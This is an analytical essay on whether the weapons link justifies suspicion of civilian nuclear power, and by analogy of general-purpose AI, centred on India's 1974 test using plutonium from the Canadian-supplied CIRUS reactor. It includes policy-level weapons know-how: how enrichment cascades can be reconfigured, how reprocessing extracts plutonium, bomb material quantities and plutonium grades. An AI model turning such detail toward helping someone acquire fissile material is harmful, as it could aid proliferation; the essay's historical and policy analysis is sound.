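# Did the weapons link justify suspicion of civilian nuclear power, and does it justify suspicion of general-purpose AI?

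## What reactors share with bombs, and what suspicion can mean

Nuclear power stations and nuclear weapons both release energy through fission, the splitting of heavy atoms. People have argued for as long as both have existed over whether distrust of the weapons should extend to the power stations.

In April 2019 Joshua Goldstein, Staffan Qvist and Steven Pinker wrote in the *New York Times* that nuclear power was safe and clean but held back by an "irrational dread". They said that power plants "have not contributed to weapons proliferation", the spread of nuclear weapons to more countries. Four decades earlier, *Nuclear Power and Nuclear Bombs* (Lovins, Lovins and Ross, 1980) had called nuclear power "the main driving force behind proliferation", on the grounds that every way of fuelling a reactor puts bomb materials, or the means of making them, within a government's reach.

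Goldstein and his co-authors relied on a count of 24 countries that had nuclear power but no weapons, and two, Israel and North Korea, that had weapons but no nuclear power. Lowry (2019), in *Nuclear nonsense showcased in New York*, reprinted their article and answered with two cases. He wrote that North Korea made its plutonium in a copy of a British power reactor, and that India made its own in CANDU power reactors from Canada. The two sides are partly counting different things. North Korea copied the design of a power station but had no nuclear electricity industry, so it supports both sides. The Canadian reactor behind India's 1974 nuclear test, however, was a research reactor, not a CANDU.

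### Two routes to fissile material

A bomb needs fissile material, meaning uranium or plutonium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. There are two ways to get it.

One technology that reactors and bombs share is enrichment. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent of the fissile isotope uranium-235. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to a few per cent, while weapon-makers want about 90 per cent. Because the two isotopes behave alike chemically, an enrichment plant has to separate them by weight. Ferguson's *Proliferation Risks of Nuclear Power Programs* describes the usual method, in which a centrifuge spins uranium in gas form and slightly separates the lighter molecules from the heavier ones. Engineers connect many centrifuges in a "cascade" to increase the enrichment step by step. The same machines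 can make reactor fuel or bomb material. To switch from fuel to bomb material, an operator could rearrange the connections, which would take from several days to a few weeks depending on the plant, or pass the uranium through the existing cascade four or five times in all. A first-generation bomb would take about 25 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium. At 20 per cent enrichment, a bomb would take more than 200 kilograms.

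The other route uses a reactor. Some of the uranium-238 in the fuel absorbs neutrons and turns, after two quick radioactive decays, into plutonium-239. This happens in any uranium-fuelled reactor, whatever its owner intends. At first the plutonium is out of reach because used fuel is lethally radioactive. A reprocessing plant extracts it by chopping up the fuel behind heavy shielding, dissolving it in hot nitric acid and drawing off the uranium and plutonium with a solvent. Separated plutonium is not very radioactive, and Ferguson advises guarding it like a weapon.

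| Step | Does nuclear electricity need it? | What it offers a bomb-maker |
|---|---|---|
| Mining and refining uranium | Yes, but a country can import | Raw material for both routes |
| Enrichment to a few per cent | Yes for most reactors, but a country can buy the fuel; CANDU reactors burn natural uranium | Machines that can go on to 90 per cent |
| Enrichment to about 90 per cent | No for ordinary power reactors | Bomb material |
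| Running a reactor | Yes | Plutonium, locked in used fuel |
| Reprocessing | No; some countries do it to recycle plutonium as fuel | Bomb material |

A country that wants only electricity can therefore do without the two most sensitive kinds of plant. Ferguson estimates that a country needs more than eight large reactors before making its own fuel becomes economical, and few countries have that many.

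The make-up of plutonium from power stations is only a weak barrier to using it in weapons, though some people in the nuclear industry have argued that such plutonium is useless for that purpose. Fuel stays in a power reactor for a long time and builds up plutonium isotopes that can start the chain reaction too early and spoil the explosion. Weapons-grade plutonium contains less than 6 per cent of these isotopes, and reactor-grade more than 18 per cent. The US Department of Energy stated in 1997 that reactor-grade plutonium is usable in weapons. Lovins (1980), in *Nuclear weapons and power-reactor plutonium*, argued that a modestly sophisticated design would make it explode powerfully and predictably. Ferguson says only that some nuclear yield would be likely. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium, and by Lovins's figures a large light-water reactor, the most common type,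 makes 210 to 240 kilograms a year.

Research reactors supply neutrons for experiments, make medical isotopes and train staff, and they generate no electricity. Most are far smaller than power reactors, but many have run on highly enriched uranium, and the larger ones can make enough plutonium to be useful for weapons. In the mid-1970s Resources' *Proliferation an old concern renewed* traced every existing weapon either to an avowed weapons programme or to plutonium from reactors designed for "research". By that account, civilian nuclear technology had contributed to bombs even though power stations had not.

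### The line drawn in 1946

American officials saw the overlap at once. Early in 1946 a US government panel, with the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer as its main drafter, produced *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* on how the world might control atomic energy. Work on peaceful uses and work on bombs, the panel wrote, are "in much of their course interchangeable and interdependent". To raise their standard of living, countries everywhere wanted the same industry that a bomb requires.

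The panel therefore concluded that a ban on weapons would fail if it relied on inspection alone, a conclusion that later policymakers ignored. A single enrichment plant of the type then in use might need 300 inspectors. The work would be too dreary to attract able people, and inspectors cannot look for a process they have never heard of. Above all, a government that suspected its neighbour of cheating would have a strong motive to start its own secret programme.

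The panel proposed instead to separate dangerous nuclear activities from safe ones. It called an activity dangerous if the plant, as built or after small alterations, could be used to get the raw material, make fissile material, or turn that material into weapons. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* counts uranium mining and refining as dangerous, along with all enrichment, reactors that make plutonium, the plants that extract it, and research on atomic explosives. An international authority would run these. Nations and private firms could have the rest: radioactive tracers for medicine and science, small research reactors, and certain power reactors. The panel considered giving the authority everything but decided against it because it expected a total monopoly to cause resentment and encourage deceit.

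Power reactors were hard to classify. The panel counted one as safe, with some supervision, if it burned "denatured" fuel and contained no fresh uranium or thorium from which to breed more fissile material. Denaturing fissile material means mixing in something that makes it unsuitable for bombs and is hard to remove. A government that seized the fuel of such a reactor might need two or three years to make a few weapons. But that fuel had to be produced first, and the panel estimated that each kilowatt from a safe reactor would require about one kilowatt from a dangerous one.

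Denaturing has worked for uranium but not for plutonium. Ordinary reactor fuel is in effect uranium-235 diluted with uranium-238, and only an enrichment plant can separate the two. Lovins wrote in a 1980 paper that there is no way to denature plutonium. The panel had partly expected this kind of problem, warning that the line between safe and dangerous "will not stay fixed" and that an agency unable to keep redrawing it would not deserve confidence.

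### The treaty bargain and safeguards

The United Nations never adopted the plan. Within a few years the United States had turned to Atoms for Peace, a policy of supplying other countries with civilian nuclear technology in return for periodic inspections and promises of peaceful use. In *Nuclear Power and Weapons*, Gilinsky (2011), a former member of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes this as abandoning what the 1946 panel had understood.

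The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, turned the exchange into law. Countries without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them and accept inspection. In return, Article IV recognises their right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the treaty's five recognised nuclear powers promise to pursue disarmament. Article IV neither names nor excludes enrichment and reprocessing, but governments have usually read it as covering both. Argentina, Brazil and Japan have pursued one or both under inspection. Iran has claimed the same right, and its case deadlocked the treaty's review conference in May 2026 (Goodman, 2026, *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*).

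Safeguards are the inspections and accounting, mostly by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), that are meant to detect the diversion of nuclear material. Under the standard agreement, a state declares the type and quantity of its material and the agency checks that the declaration is correct and complete, according to the Arms Control Association. The IAEA's *Safeguards Overview* describes the daily work as bookkeeping backed by visits, cameras and tamper-proof seals. Many states have also signed an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to look for undeclared activities. The agency applied safeguards in 190 states in 2024, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. Nuclear Engineering International also reports that 181 of 189 states had the standard agreement in 2023, and that 136 of those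 also had the protocol.

Safeguards can at most detect misuse. Ferguson points out that a government that owns an enrichment plant can expel the inspectors and renounce its agreement, and what matters then is how long it needs to finish a bomb. Lovins and colleagues added that measurements at a large reprocessing plant are too imprecise to rule out losing enough plutonium each year for many bombs.

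### Why the question comes up again for AI

Developers train a general-purpose AI model for a wide range of tasks, whereas older systems did one job, such as filtering spam or reading X-rays. The model learns from an enormous amount of text and code, and further training makes it an assistant that can answer questions, write software and operate other programs. Its abilities are dual-use, meaning they have both peaceful and harmful uses. A model must find a security flaw before it can repair it, and an intruder could use the same ability to break in. The same explanation of how a virus infects cells could help a medical student or somebody planning an attack.

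People ask the same question about AI that the 1946 panel asked about atomic energy, which is whether someone can remove or withhold the dangerous ability while keeping the useful one. A country can run power stations without owning a reprocessing plant, but it is much less obvious that a model can be good at programming and bad at hacking.

### Broad and targeted suspicion

"Suspicion" of a technology can mean two quite different attitudes, and much of the quarrel over nuclear power comes from running them together.

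Broad suspicion is distrust of a whole technology, which people express by opposing it or restricting all of it. Lovins and colleagues were openly suspicious of nuclear power in this sense. They thought peaceful fission could not be separated from military fission, wrote that atomic energy is "a-tomic, indivisible", and welcomed what they took to be the collapse of the nuclear industry.

Targeted suspicion is distrust of particular steps, materials, abilities or users, and it leads to inspection or control of those. For example, under the fuel-service contracts that Ferguson describes, a customer keeps its power stations but agrees not to enrich or reprocess. In return, supplier countries guarantee its reactor fuel and may also take the used fuel away. Targeted suspicion can still be severe. The 1946 panel would have put every uranium mine in the world under international management.

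People who call the weapons link irrational usually have the broad kind of suspicion in mind. Patrick Moore, an early leader of Greenpeace who sailed in 1971 to protest against American nuclear tests, later told the journalist Fareed Zakaria that the group had made "the mistake of lumping nuclear energy in with nuclear weapons". In *Images of nuclear energy* (1991), the historian Spencer Weart traces the fear back to about 1901, when people began to associate radioactivity with exploding planets and deadly rays, decades before anyone discovered fission. In the 1950s, fallout from bomb tests made radiation look like pure poison, and by around 1970 the dread had shifted to civilian reactors. In an interview with Pethokoukis, *My chat (+transcript) with Spencer Weart on the history of nuclear energy*, Weart later called this "displacement", meaning that people who could not bear to think about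 nuclear war worried about reactors instead.

This may well explain why reactors frightened people more than coal smoke did. But it has little bearing on whether a centrifuge plant can make bomb material, because a belief someone got from monster films can still be true. Weart writes mostly about fear of radiation and of secretive authorities, and he grants that there were also rational arguments against reactors.

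### Four tests

Four questions help decide how much suspicion of either technology is justified: whether the civilian activity makes the weapon easier to build, whether it makes the weapon more likely, whether the dangerous part can be separated from the rest, and what harm the suspicion itself does.

Specialists largely agree that civilian nuclear power makes a bomb easier to build. In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), the political scientist Nicholas Miller sorts the traditional worries into means, motivation and cover. A power programme trains nuclear engineers, produces plutonium and gives a country a reason to build fuel plants. It also provides an innocent explanation for purchases that would otherwise look military. Gilinsky adds that a bomb-maker who starts from reactor fuel instead of natural uranium can cut the remaining enrichment work by up to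 a factor of five. All this adds to nuclear latency, the ability to build a weapon fairly quickly without having built one. Miller doubts that energy programmes often lead to proliferation, but he accepts that they increase a state's technical capacity. The corresponding measure for AI is uplift, the help towards causing harm that a person gets from a model beyond what other sources give.

A country may have the means to build a bomb for decades and never use them, so likelihood has to be judged separately. Miller argues that a power programme also restrains a government, because it attracts foreign intelligence services and inspectors and makes sanctions more costly. He suggests that the old fear was partly a "self-defeating prophecy", since governments that expected reactors to spread the bomb worked hard to prevent it. Goldstein and his co-authors make a similar point when they credit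 the good record to "robust international controls". If they are right, targeted suspicion helped produce the record they cite against general suspicion. The statistics for all countries bear directly on likelihood, but Gilinsky doubts that the past is the best guide. He emphasises "not history, but opportunity", because a government in a hurry will take its explosive material from the nearest source, which could be the commercial sector.

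The civilian nuclear technology with the strongest claim to being separable from weapons is a light-water reactor that runs on imported fuel in a country with no reprocessing plant. But in the 1970s scientists at Oak Ridge, an American government laboratory, sketched a small "quick-and-dirty" reprocessing plant that a country might build in about a year and that could separate a bomb's worth of plutonium every week. Defenders of commercial reprocessing used the sketch to argue that banning large plants was pointless. Lovins and colleagues replied that if a small plant was that easy to build, no reactor was safe from weapons use. Gilinsky makes the same point against light-water reactors. The plant was only a design, and its claimed output was untested. Still, it suggests that a country with such a reactor might be able to add the missing reprocessing step in about a year.

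The two sides are furthest apart on the number of deaths. Goldstein and his co-authors put deaths from coal smoke at more than half a million a year. *Nuclear Fear* (2021) cites a far higher estimate of 8.7 million early deaths a year from particles from all fossil fuels. For the Chernobyl accident, it cites the World Health Organization's count of 4,000 deaths and an extreme estimate of 60,000. Weart told Pethokoukis, after first saying 400,000, that about 40,000 people had died from the coal that Japan and Germany burned when they shut reactors after the 2011 Fukushima accident. Only part of any such toll can be attributed to the weapons link, because people also opposed reactors over accidents, waste and expense, and nobody has a good way to estimate how much each reason contributed.

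Lovins and colleagues thought the world would lose nothing by giving up nuclear power, because it was uncommercial and a slow way to replace oil. Their forecast, at least, was wrong. They wrote in 1980 that the industry was "rapidly disappearing", but in the late 2000s Ferguson counted about 440 reactors operating in 31 countries and supplying some 16 per cent of the world's electricity.

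## India's 1974 test and the reactor Canada supplied

On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device beneath the desert of Rajasthan. The plutonium came from CIRUS, a research reactor that Canada had supplied in return for a promise of peaceful use. *Dateline New Delhi* (1986), published in Foreign Policy, described India as the first and only country to have exploded a bomb made from materials imported for peaceful purposes. The case is unusually easy to follow because Canadian and American officials wrote about their concerns for years before the test, and much of what they wrote is now public.

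### The offer and the promise

India began its nuclear programme to pursue science and generate electricity. The physicist Homi Bhabha persuaded Prime Minister Jawaharlal Nehru to invest in atomic energy soon after independence in 1947, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Indian Nuclear Program* (2018). Nehru called the bomb a "symbol of evil", but he also said that if India were ever forced to use atomic energy for other purposes, "possibly no pious sentiments of any of us" would prevent it.

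In 1955 Canada agreed to give India a reactor modelled on its NRX research reactor at Chalk River. The two governments signed the agreement in April 1956 under the Colombo Plan, an aid scheme for Asia. According to the archive entry *CIRUS Reactor* (1956), Canada paid the external costs of designing and making the reactor and trained its operators. India provided the site, labour and local materials, and both sides agreed that the reactor would serve only peaceful purposes.

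The United States supplied the reactor's heavy water under its Atoms for Peace policy. Heavy water contains a heavier form of hydrogen and slows neutrons while absorbing very few of them. A reactor filled with it can run on natural uranium, so India didn't need an enrichment plant. The reactor was originally called CIR, for Canada-India Reactor, and "US" was added to the name when the United States supplied the heavy water, according to the Indian disarmament coalition CNDP (2022).

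India made both suppliers the same promise, and neither had an effective way to check it. *Memorandum of Conversation* (1960) gives a good account of how this came about. It comes from the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington that publishes declassified documents. In April 1960 Harry Williamson of the Canadian embassy showed an American official a confidential letter that Canada's High Commissioner had sent to Nehru two months earlier. Williamson would not let the official keep a copy.

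Under the letter, Canada would supply up to 100 fuel elements, and India's Atomic Energy Commission would keep the records and inspect itself. If Canada asked for an audit, the two countries would carry it out and write the report together. The audit would cover only the plutonium from Canadian fuel. But Canada conceded in the same letter that this was impossible, because the reactor would also hold Indian fuel and nobody could tell which fuel the plutonium had come from. The American told Williamson he thought Canada had no safeguards at all.

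Williamson said off the record that he agreed. He explained that the president of the state company Atomic Energy of Canada Limited had negotiated the original deal with Bhabha, and that Canada's foreign ministry had learned of it only afterwards. Three days later he offered a better defence. He said the 1956 agreement was made before anyone put much stress on safeguards, so Canada had no precedent to follow. He added that if Canada had refused India's terms, India would have finished the reactor alone with its own fuel, and a breakdown would have damaged Canada's reputation.

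The American's indignation was a little selective, since the US agreement on heavy water had no provision for inspection either. Ray Cline, who headed the State Department's intelligence bureau, reviewed both contracts twelve years later and reported this to the director of the CIA in *Possibility of an Indian Nuclear Test* (Cline, 1972).

### Plutonium at Trombay

CIRUS first sustained a chain reaction in July 1960 at Trombay, outside Bombay, in the complex later named the Bhabha Atomic Research Centre. India put a reprocessing plant in the same complex and, according to the Wisconsin Project's *India Nuclear Milestones*, began extracting plutonium there in 1964. The physicist R. Rajaraman puts the plant's original capacity at 30 tons of fuel a year. CIRUS discharged about 10 tons a year, based on figures in his *Estimates of India's Fissile Material Stocks* (2008), so the plant had ample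 spare capacity.

Officials in both countries called the reprocessing plant Indian-made. *Cirus reactor's role in a U.S.-India nuclear agreement*, an essay reposted on an Indian defence forum, instead attributes the plant to a secret consortium of American and European companies. The Canadian peace group Artistes pour la paix, in *Canada's plutonium mishap in India was 50 years ago this week*, says the United States encouraged India to take up reprocessing. Neither is a neutral source. If they are right, foreigners helped with reprocessing, the most sensitive step, as well as with the reactor.

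The amount of plutonium CIRUS could make depended mainly on how much heat it produced, because the fissions that release heat also release the neutrons that turn uranium-238 into plutonium. CIRUS produced 40 megawatts of heat, so running nonstop for 365 days would produce 14,600 megawatt-days. Rajaraman allows about 0.9 grams of plutonium per megawatt-day, which gives 13.1 kilograms a year.

No reactor runs all the time. The figure falls to 6.6 kilograms at 50 per cent use and 10.5 kilograms at 80 per cent, the same range Dawn reported in 2005. Rajaraman assumes 70 per cent use for most of the reactor's life, which gives about 9 kilograms.

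The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as a "significant quantity", roughly the amount at which it cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. CIRUS produced more than that in any year when it ran more than about 61 per cent of the time. The device that India exploded contained at most 8 kilograms, and Rajaraman counts 5 kilograms for each Indian weapon, so a year's output was enough for one bomb and sometimes two. A large light-water power reactor makes more than twenty times as much plutonium each year as CIRUS did, on the figures Lovins gave.

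Cline estimated that CIRUS might have made as much as 70 kilograms of plutonium by early 1972, and that India could already have extracted 50 to 60 kilograms of it. The extracted amount would be six or seven significant quantities.

The length of time fuel spends in the reactor also matters, because plutonium is best for weapons when the fuel is removed early. In May 1964, five months before China tested its first bomb, American intelligence reported that India was changing the fuel core of CIRUS every six months. Hughes (1964), in *Indian Nuclear Weapons Development*, told the Secretary of State that this was quick for ordinary research but the best interval for producing weapons-grade plutonium. His bureau concluded that India had deliberately taken a first step towards a bomb by deciding to have uninspected weapons-grade plutonium on demand, or at least the capacity to make it. Deciding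 to have plutonium available was not the same as deciding to build a bomb, and the evidence that India decided to build one comes from several years later.

### India's claim to "peaceful" explosions

China had defeated India in a border war in 1962, and its nuclear test in October 1964 strengthened the Indian advocates of a bomb, of whom Bhabha was the most prominent. Nehru's successor, Lal Bahadur Shastri, opposed a weapon, but Bhabha won him over to "peaceful nuclear explosions" for engineering work. The idea was respectable at the time because the United States was exploring it in Project Plowshare. Bhabha went to Washington in February 1965 to ask for help, but the Americans turned him down. He had told Under Secretary of State George Ball that India could make a device in 18 months, or in six with an American blueprint.

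A nuclear device that can dig a harbour can also destroy a city, so a right to peaceful explosions amounts to a right to build a bomb. Yet Cline noted that the CIRUS contracts did not specifically rule out "peaceful" explosions, and that India had rejected the American and Canadian reading, under which any nuclear explosion counted as a weapons test. According to the National Security Archive, India insisted on freedom to use nuclear technology for any peaceful purpose, including explosions. When it refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, one of its complaints was that the treaty did not distinguish between military and peaceful explosions.

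The suppliers saw the risk before the test. Canadian inspectors who visited the reactor in June 1968 were unsettled to find data suggesting that India was moving towards a nuclear device, as Firstpost recounts in *US was wary of India's nuclear programme even in 1960s* (2022). In 1970 the State Department wrote to the Indian government that the United States would not accept an explosion with CIRUS plutonium as a peaceful use. At about the same time, India stopped releasing statistics on its plutonium production. The Canadian prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, then warned India directly against using Canadian plutonium in any nuclear device.

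Over the next few years, officials in several countries guessed at what India would do, and the National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011) prints many of their guesses. They agreed fairly well on what India could do. Canadian specialists thought it could produce a device in less than a year. Officials were much worse at judging what India intended. James Lorne Gray, a senior Canadian nuclear official just back from India, told the Americans in March 1972 that there was "no chance" of a test while Indira Gandhi was prime minister and Homi Sethna ran the Atomic Energy Commission. A Japanese diplomat, Ryohei Murata, reported in June that the Indians had decided to go ahead and would use the Thar Desert. He was right about the place and nearly right about the decision, but the Americans discounted his report because it was not his ministry's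 official view.

In August 1972 the American agencies jointly put the odds at "roughly even" that India had decided to test. Gandhi approved the test the following month. A later American review concluded that the agencies should have put the odds at 60 to 40 in favour, and that their reporting on the subject had declined during the 20 months before the explosion. Nuclear proliferation was a low priority for President Nixon's White House.

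Officials in both Ottawa and Washington correctly suspected India and the CIRUS reactor years before the test, but they made poor use of the information. To act on their suspicion, they needed powers such as a right to measure the plutonium or take back the fuel, and the suppliers had signed those away before CIRUS started up.

A team of about 75 scientists at the Bhabha centre built the device. The museum puts its yield at 8 kilotons of TNT, and the Wisconsin Project at 8 to 12. India called it a peaceful nuclear explosion, but Raja Ramanna, the physicist who led the design team, later admitted that "the Pokhran test was a bomb". On the day of the test, David Schneider of the State Department reviewed the case in a cable, *Indian Nuclear Explosion* (1974). If the plutonium came from CIRUS, he wrote, the United States had a problem with the Indian government, which did not share the American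 interpretation. He also checked whether Indian officials had lied. They had said only that studies were under way, and he concluded, "We find no dissimulation here." Canada ended its nuclear aid, and governments that sold nuclear technology began to tighten their rules.

### Does a research reactor count against power stations?

CIRUS never supplied electricity. Defenders of nuclear power can therefore argue that the Indian case counts against giving away research reactors without inspection, not against power stations. US Secretary of State Henry Kissinger made a similar argument to defend the United States, without mentioning that it had supplied heavy water for CIRUS. According to Artistes pour la paix, he told reporters that the material came from Canada's reactor, which lacked "appropriate safeguards", and that no safeguarded American reactor was involved.

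Cline's 1972 survey is a good test of this defence because it covered every Indian reactor that could make kilograms of plutonium.

| Reactors | Electricity? | Right of inspection? | Cline's judgement of the plutonium |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIRUS | No | No | Suitable for weapons |
| Tarapur: two American-type reactors | Yes | Yes | Unsuitable, because operators cannot change the fuel while the reactor runs |
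| Rajasthan: two Canadian CANDU reactors, the first about to start | Yes | Yes | Excellent for weapons; about 160 kg a year from each |
| Kalpakkam: two CANDU-type reactors that India was building alone | Yes | No | "Virtually ideal" for weapons; about 160 kg a year from each |

The defence works for Tarapur but not for the CANDU reactors, which Cline thought could make far more weapons-grade plutonium than CIRUS. Their operators can replace fuel while the reactor is running, so they can remove it early, although doing this at full scale would use a great deal of uranium.

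Cline still expected India to leave the Rajasthan reactors alone because they were subject to inspection. Canada and India had agreed on controls there, and in June 1971 the IAEA had approved a request to administer them. India had enough plutonium from CIRUS for a modest series of tests until Kalpakkam came into operation, so it had no need to start a quarrel over Rajasthan. This evidence suggests that India didn't use its power stations for the 1974 bomb because some were a poor source of plutonium, others were under inspection, and CIRUS was available.

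After the test, Gray declared publicly that the material could not have come from the Rajasthan power station. Canadian inspectors who had repeatedly visited the Indian sites privately disagreed, according to a secret cable from the American embassy in Ottawa (U.S. State Department, 1974). They accepted that the device itself might have used none of Rajasthan's plutonium. But they knew that several fuel bundles had left the station after very little use, and they believed the station had added to India's weapons-grade stock. The embassy also reported that many Canadian specialists feared the CANDU would become known as a "do-it-yourself bomb kit".

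This evidence is thin because the inspectors gave no quantity, and the reactor had begun operating only in 1973, so some lightly used fuel would not be surprising. Rajaraman, writing with three more decades of information, treats the first fuel out of India's CANDU reactors as a small contribution and leaves it out of his total. The cable does show that inspecting a CANDU was harder than it sounded, because the operators could change the fuel at any time and inspectors had trouble confirming how long each bundle had been in the reactor.

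Whatever happened at Rajasthan, the power programme and the bomb shared people and institutions. Ramanna directed the research centre that served the whole nuclear programme, and he also led the design of the device. Sethna's Atomic Energy Commission was responsible for both. Canada had trained Indian staff to run CIRUS, and their skills spread beyond that reactor. The power programme also gave India a reason for reprocessing. India planned to fuel a later generation of power reactors, called fast breeders, with plutonium, so it could explain a plutonium plant without mentioning weapons. If India had never wanted nuclear electricity, the plant at Trombay would have been much harder to justify.

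The link between civilian and military nuclear work continued after 1974. The Wisconsin Project describes the first Rajasthan reactor as the model for India's later power reactors outside safeguards, and an Indian official said in 1986 that India was reprocessing fuel from one such station, near Madras. Rajaraman calculates that by mid-2007 the country's 13 uninspected power reactors had discharged nearly 13 tons of plutonium. Most of it was not weapons-grade, but he points out that the government was free to use it to fuel a breeder reactor, and that the breeder then under construction could make up to 144 kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium a year, compared with about 9 from CIRUS.

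These are estimates of what India could do. Nayyar, Toor and Mian (1997) made a similar calculation in *Fissile material production potential in South Asia* of how much weapons-grade plutonium India's uninspected power reactors could have produced, and said they were not judging what India had actually done. Nobody has shown that the 1974 plutonium came from a power station.

The Indian case gives only a little support to Miller's argument that civilian programmes also restrain governments. Foreign involvement did give outsiders information. The Canadian inspectors noticed trouble in 1968, and in 1973 the American Atomic Energy Commission's representative in India became suspicious when Ramanna kept him out of the research centre. India also risked losing foreign help, and Cline's bureau counted that risk among the main reasons India would probably wait. Gandhi went ahead with the test anyway,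 because the expected penalty was not large enough, or not certain enough, to stop a government that wanted the status of a nuclear power.

It is hard to say how much difference Canada made. If Williamson was right that India would have completed the reactor alone, Canadian help did more to make the reactor earlier and more reliable than to make a bomb possible. India later built a larger plutonium-producing reactor of its own, Dhruva, which started in 1985, 25 years after CIRUS. Indian engineers would surely have begun it sooner without CIRUS, so 25 years overestimates the time saved. But even a much shorter delay would have put the first test well after 1974.

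### Can plutonium from ordinary power stations make a bomb?

Another defence of power stations concerns the plutonium they produce. CIRUS fuel was removed from the reactor early, so its plutonium was weapons-grade. Power-station fuel stays in much longer, so its plutonium contains more of the unwanted isotopes, chiefly plutonium-240. If those isotopes make it unsuitable for weapons, suspicion of CIRUS should not extend to ordinary power stations.

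American officials now recognise a category between weapons-grade and reactor-grade plutonium, called fuel-grade, which contains 7 to 19 per cent plutonium-240. The US government revealed in 1977 that it had exploded a device made with reactor-grade plutonium in 1962, and it released more details in the 1990s. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Additional Information Concerning Underground Nuclear Weapon Test of Reactor-Grade Plutonium*, the test was meant to find out whether such plutonium would work, it succeeded, and its yield was under 20 kilotons. Britain had supplied the plutonium.

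The argument continued because the department did not say whether it was using the old definition of "reactor-grade" or the new one. In 1962 officials had no middle category, and they called everything above 7 per cent plutonium-240 "reactor-grade". In *What Was the Pu-240 Content of the Plutonium Used in the U.S* (2013), the policy analyst Gregory Jones collects the objections that followed. The physicist Alexander DeVolpi alleged "government deception" and thought that the material was probably fuel-grade. Australian safeguards officials said the same. Bruno Pellaud, a former deputy head of the IAEA, put the plutonium-240 at only 12 per cent, citing an unnamed private source. The World Nuclear Association, which represents the industry, gave a figure that implies 13 or 14 per cent.

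Jones thinks the true figure was between 20 and 23 per cent, based on why the United States needed British plutonium. In October 1957 American officials asked Hanford, the government's main plutonium site, for 11 kilograms with 20 per cent plutonium-240. Hanford had never left fuel in a reactor for nearly as long as this required, and the fuel elements kept rupturing. It gave up in 1959 with about 10 kilograms at 15 per cent. Meanwhile, British engineers were deliberately leaving some fuel in their military reactors for a long time to see how it would behave in the civilian power stations Britain was about to open. By mid-1962 they could have supplied several kilograms at 20 to 23 per cent.

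The last piece of evidence comes from J. Carson Mark, who had headed the theoretical division at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory for 25 years. He said in 1993 that the test used plutonium with the highest plutonium-240 content available. The United States already had some at 15 per cent, so on Mark's account the test plutonium cannot have been 12 or 14 per cent, and there would have been no point in asking the British for plutonium that was not well above 15 per cent.

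Jones's explanation is more convincing than Pellaud's, though the case for it is circumstantial. Nobody outside government has seen a record of what Britain sent, and much of the case depends on one man's recollection. But Jones's explanation accounts for the British role, which the lower figures leave unexplained, and Pellaud's rival number comes from an anonymous source.

Jones also thinks people have spent too much effort on the exact number. The Department of Energy said it based its conclusion on the 1962 result, together with its whole record of nuclear tests and its ability to predict how weapons behave. A sceptic can reply that fuel from today's power stations contains the equivalent of more than 30 per cent plutonium-240, and that nobody has ever tested plutonium like that. Jones accepts this, but answers that, as far as anyone knows, no country has made a weapon from neptunium either,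 and no one doubts that it would work. The weak point in his answer is that the calculations are secret, so outsiders have to trust the governments that made them.

In *Explosive properties of reactor-grade plutonium* (1993), Mark took up the wider question of whether terrorists, or a state close to having a bomb, could use plutonium from light-water reactor fuel to make an explosive with a significantly damaging yield. He observed that doubts persisted in policy circles even though the relevant information had long been public. In *NUCLEAR WEAPONS PROLIFERATION*, DeVolpi later accused "nonproliferation dogmatists" of selectively "milking" Mark's publications to support alarm that had no other foundation.

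The Department of Energy's 1997 statement that reactor-grade plutonium is usable in weapons comes from an assessment reproduced by the Canadian anti-nuclear group CCNR (1997). The department acknowledged that weapons made from this plutonium are more complicated to design, make and handle, but it considered their performance less of a problem. It expected both unsophisticated bomb-makers and advanced nuclear powers to be able to use the material. Rajaraman, who has no American policy to defend, comes to nearly the same view. He says such plutonium is not ideal but can make a fission weapon with added care and some loss of yield.

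The industry's most defensible claim is that plutonium from long-used fuel is an unattractive choice for a government that can get better material, which India had in 1974. The Department of Energy itself expected a state or terrorist group to turn to such plutonium only if weapons-grade plutonium was not readily available. The 1962 test and the official assessments count against the stronger claim that long irradiation makes plutonium useless for bombs, and its supporters have little reply beyond doubts about what exactly the United States exploded.

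The dispute over grades of plutonium also matters less for some reactors than for others. The owner of a CANDU can avoid spoiled plutonium by taking the fuel out early. This is harder to do with a light-water reactor, and much harder to hide, because the operators have to shut the whole reactor down to reach the fuel. The IAEA's inspectors apply the same 8-kilogram threshold to plutonium from a power station as to plutonium from a reactor like CIRUS.

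## How governments and opponents of nuclear power responded after 1974

Governments that sold nuclear technology responded to India's test by tightening their terms and trying to keep enrichment and reprocessing plants from spreading to more countries. Some opponents of nuclear power concluded that the power stations had to be abandoned too. These responses, one based on targeted suspicion and the other on broad suspicion, can be compared by their achievements and drawbacks.

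### New terms for buyers

Canada was the first to act, suspending nuclear shipments to India within days of the explosion, including supplies for the second Rajasthan reactor. It ended cooperation in 1976, after the two countries failed to agree on stricter inspection. From the end of that year it would make new deals only with countries that had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty or accepted equivalent inspection of all their nuclear activities. It even withheld uranium from Western Europe and Japan during 1977 until they agreed to new conditions. India finished the Rajasthan reactor without Canadian help, several years late.

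A single seller had limited power because a buyer it refused could go elsewhere. France was the main worry. It was a large exporter, it had not signed the treaty, and according to Lovins and colleagues, the chairman of its Atomic Energy Commission had sent India a congratulatory telegram after the test. The treaty required inspection of exported nuclear equipment and material, but it didn't cover know-how.

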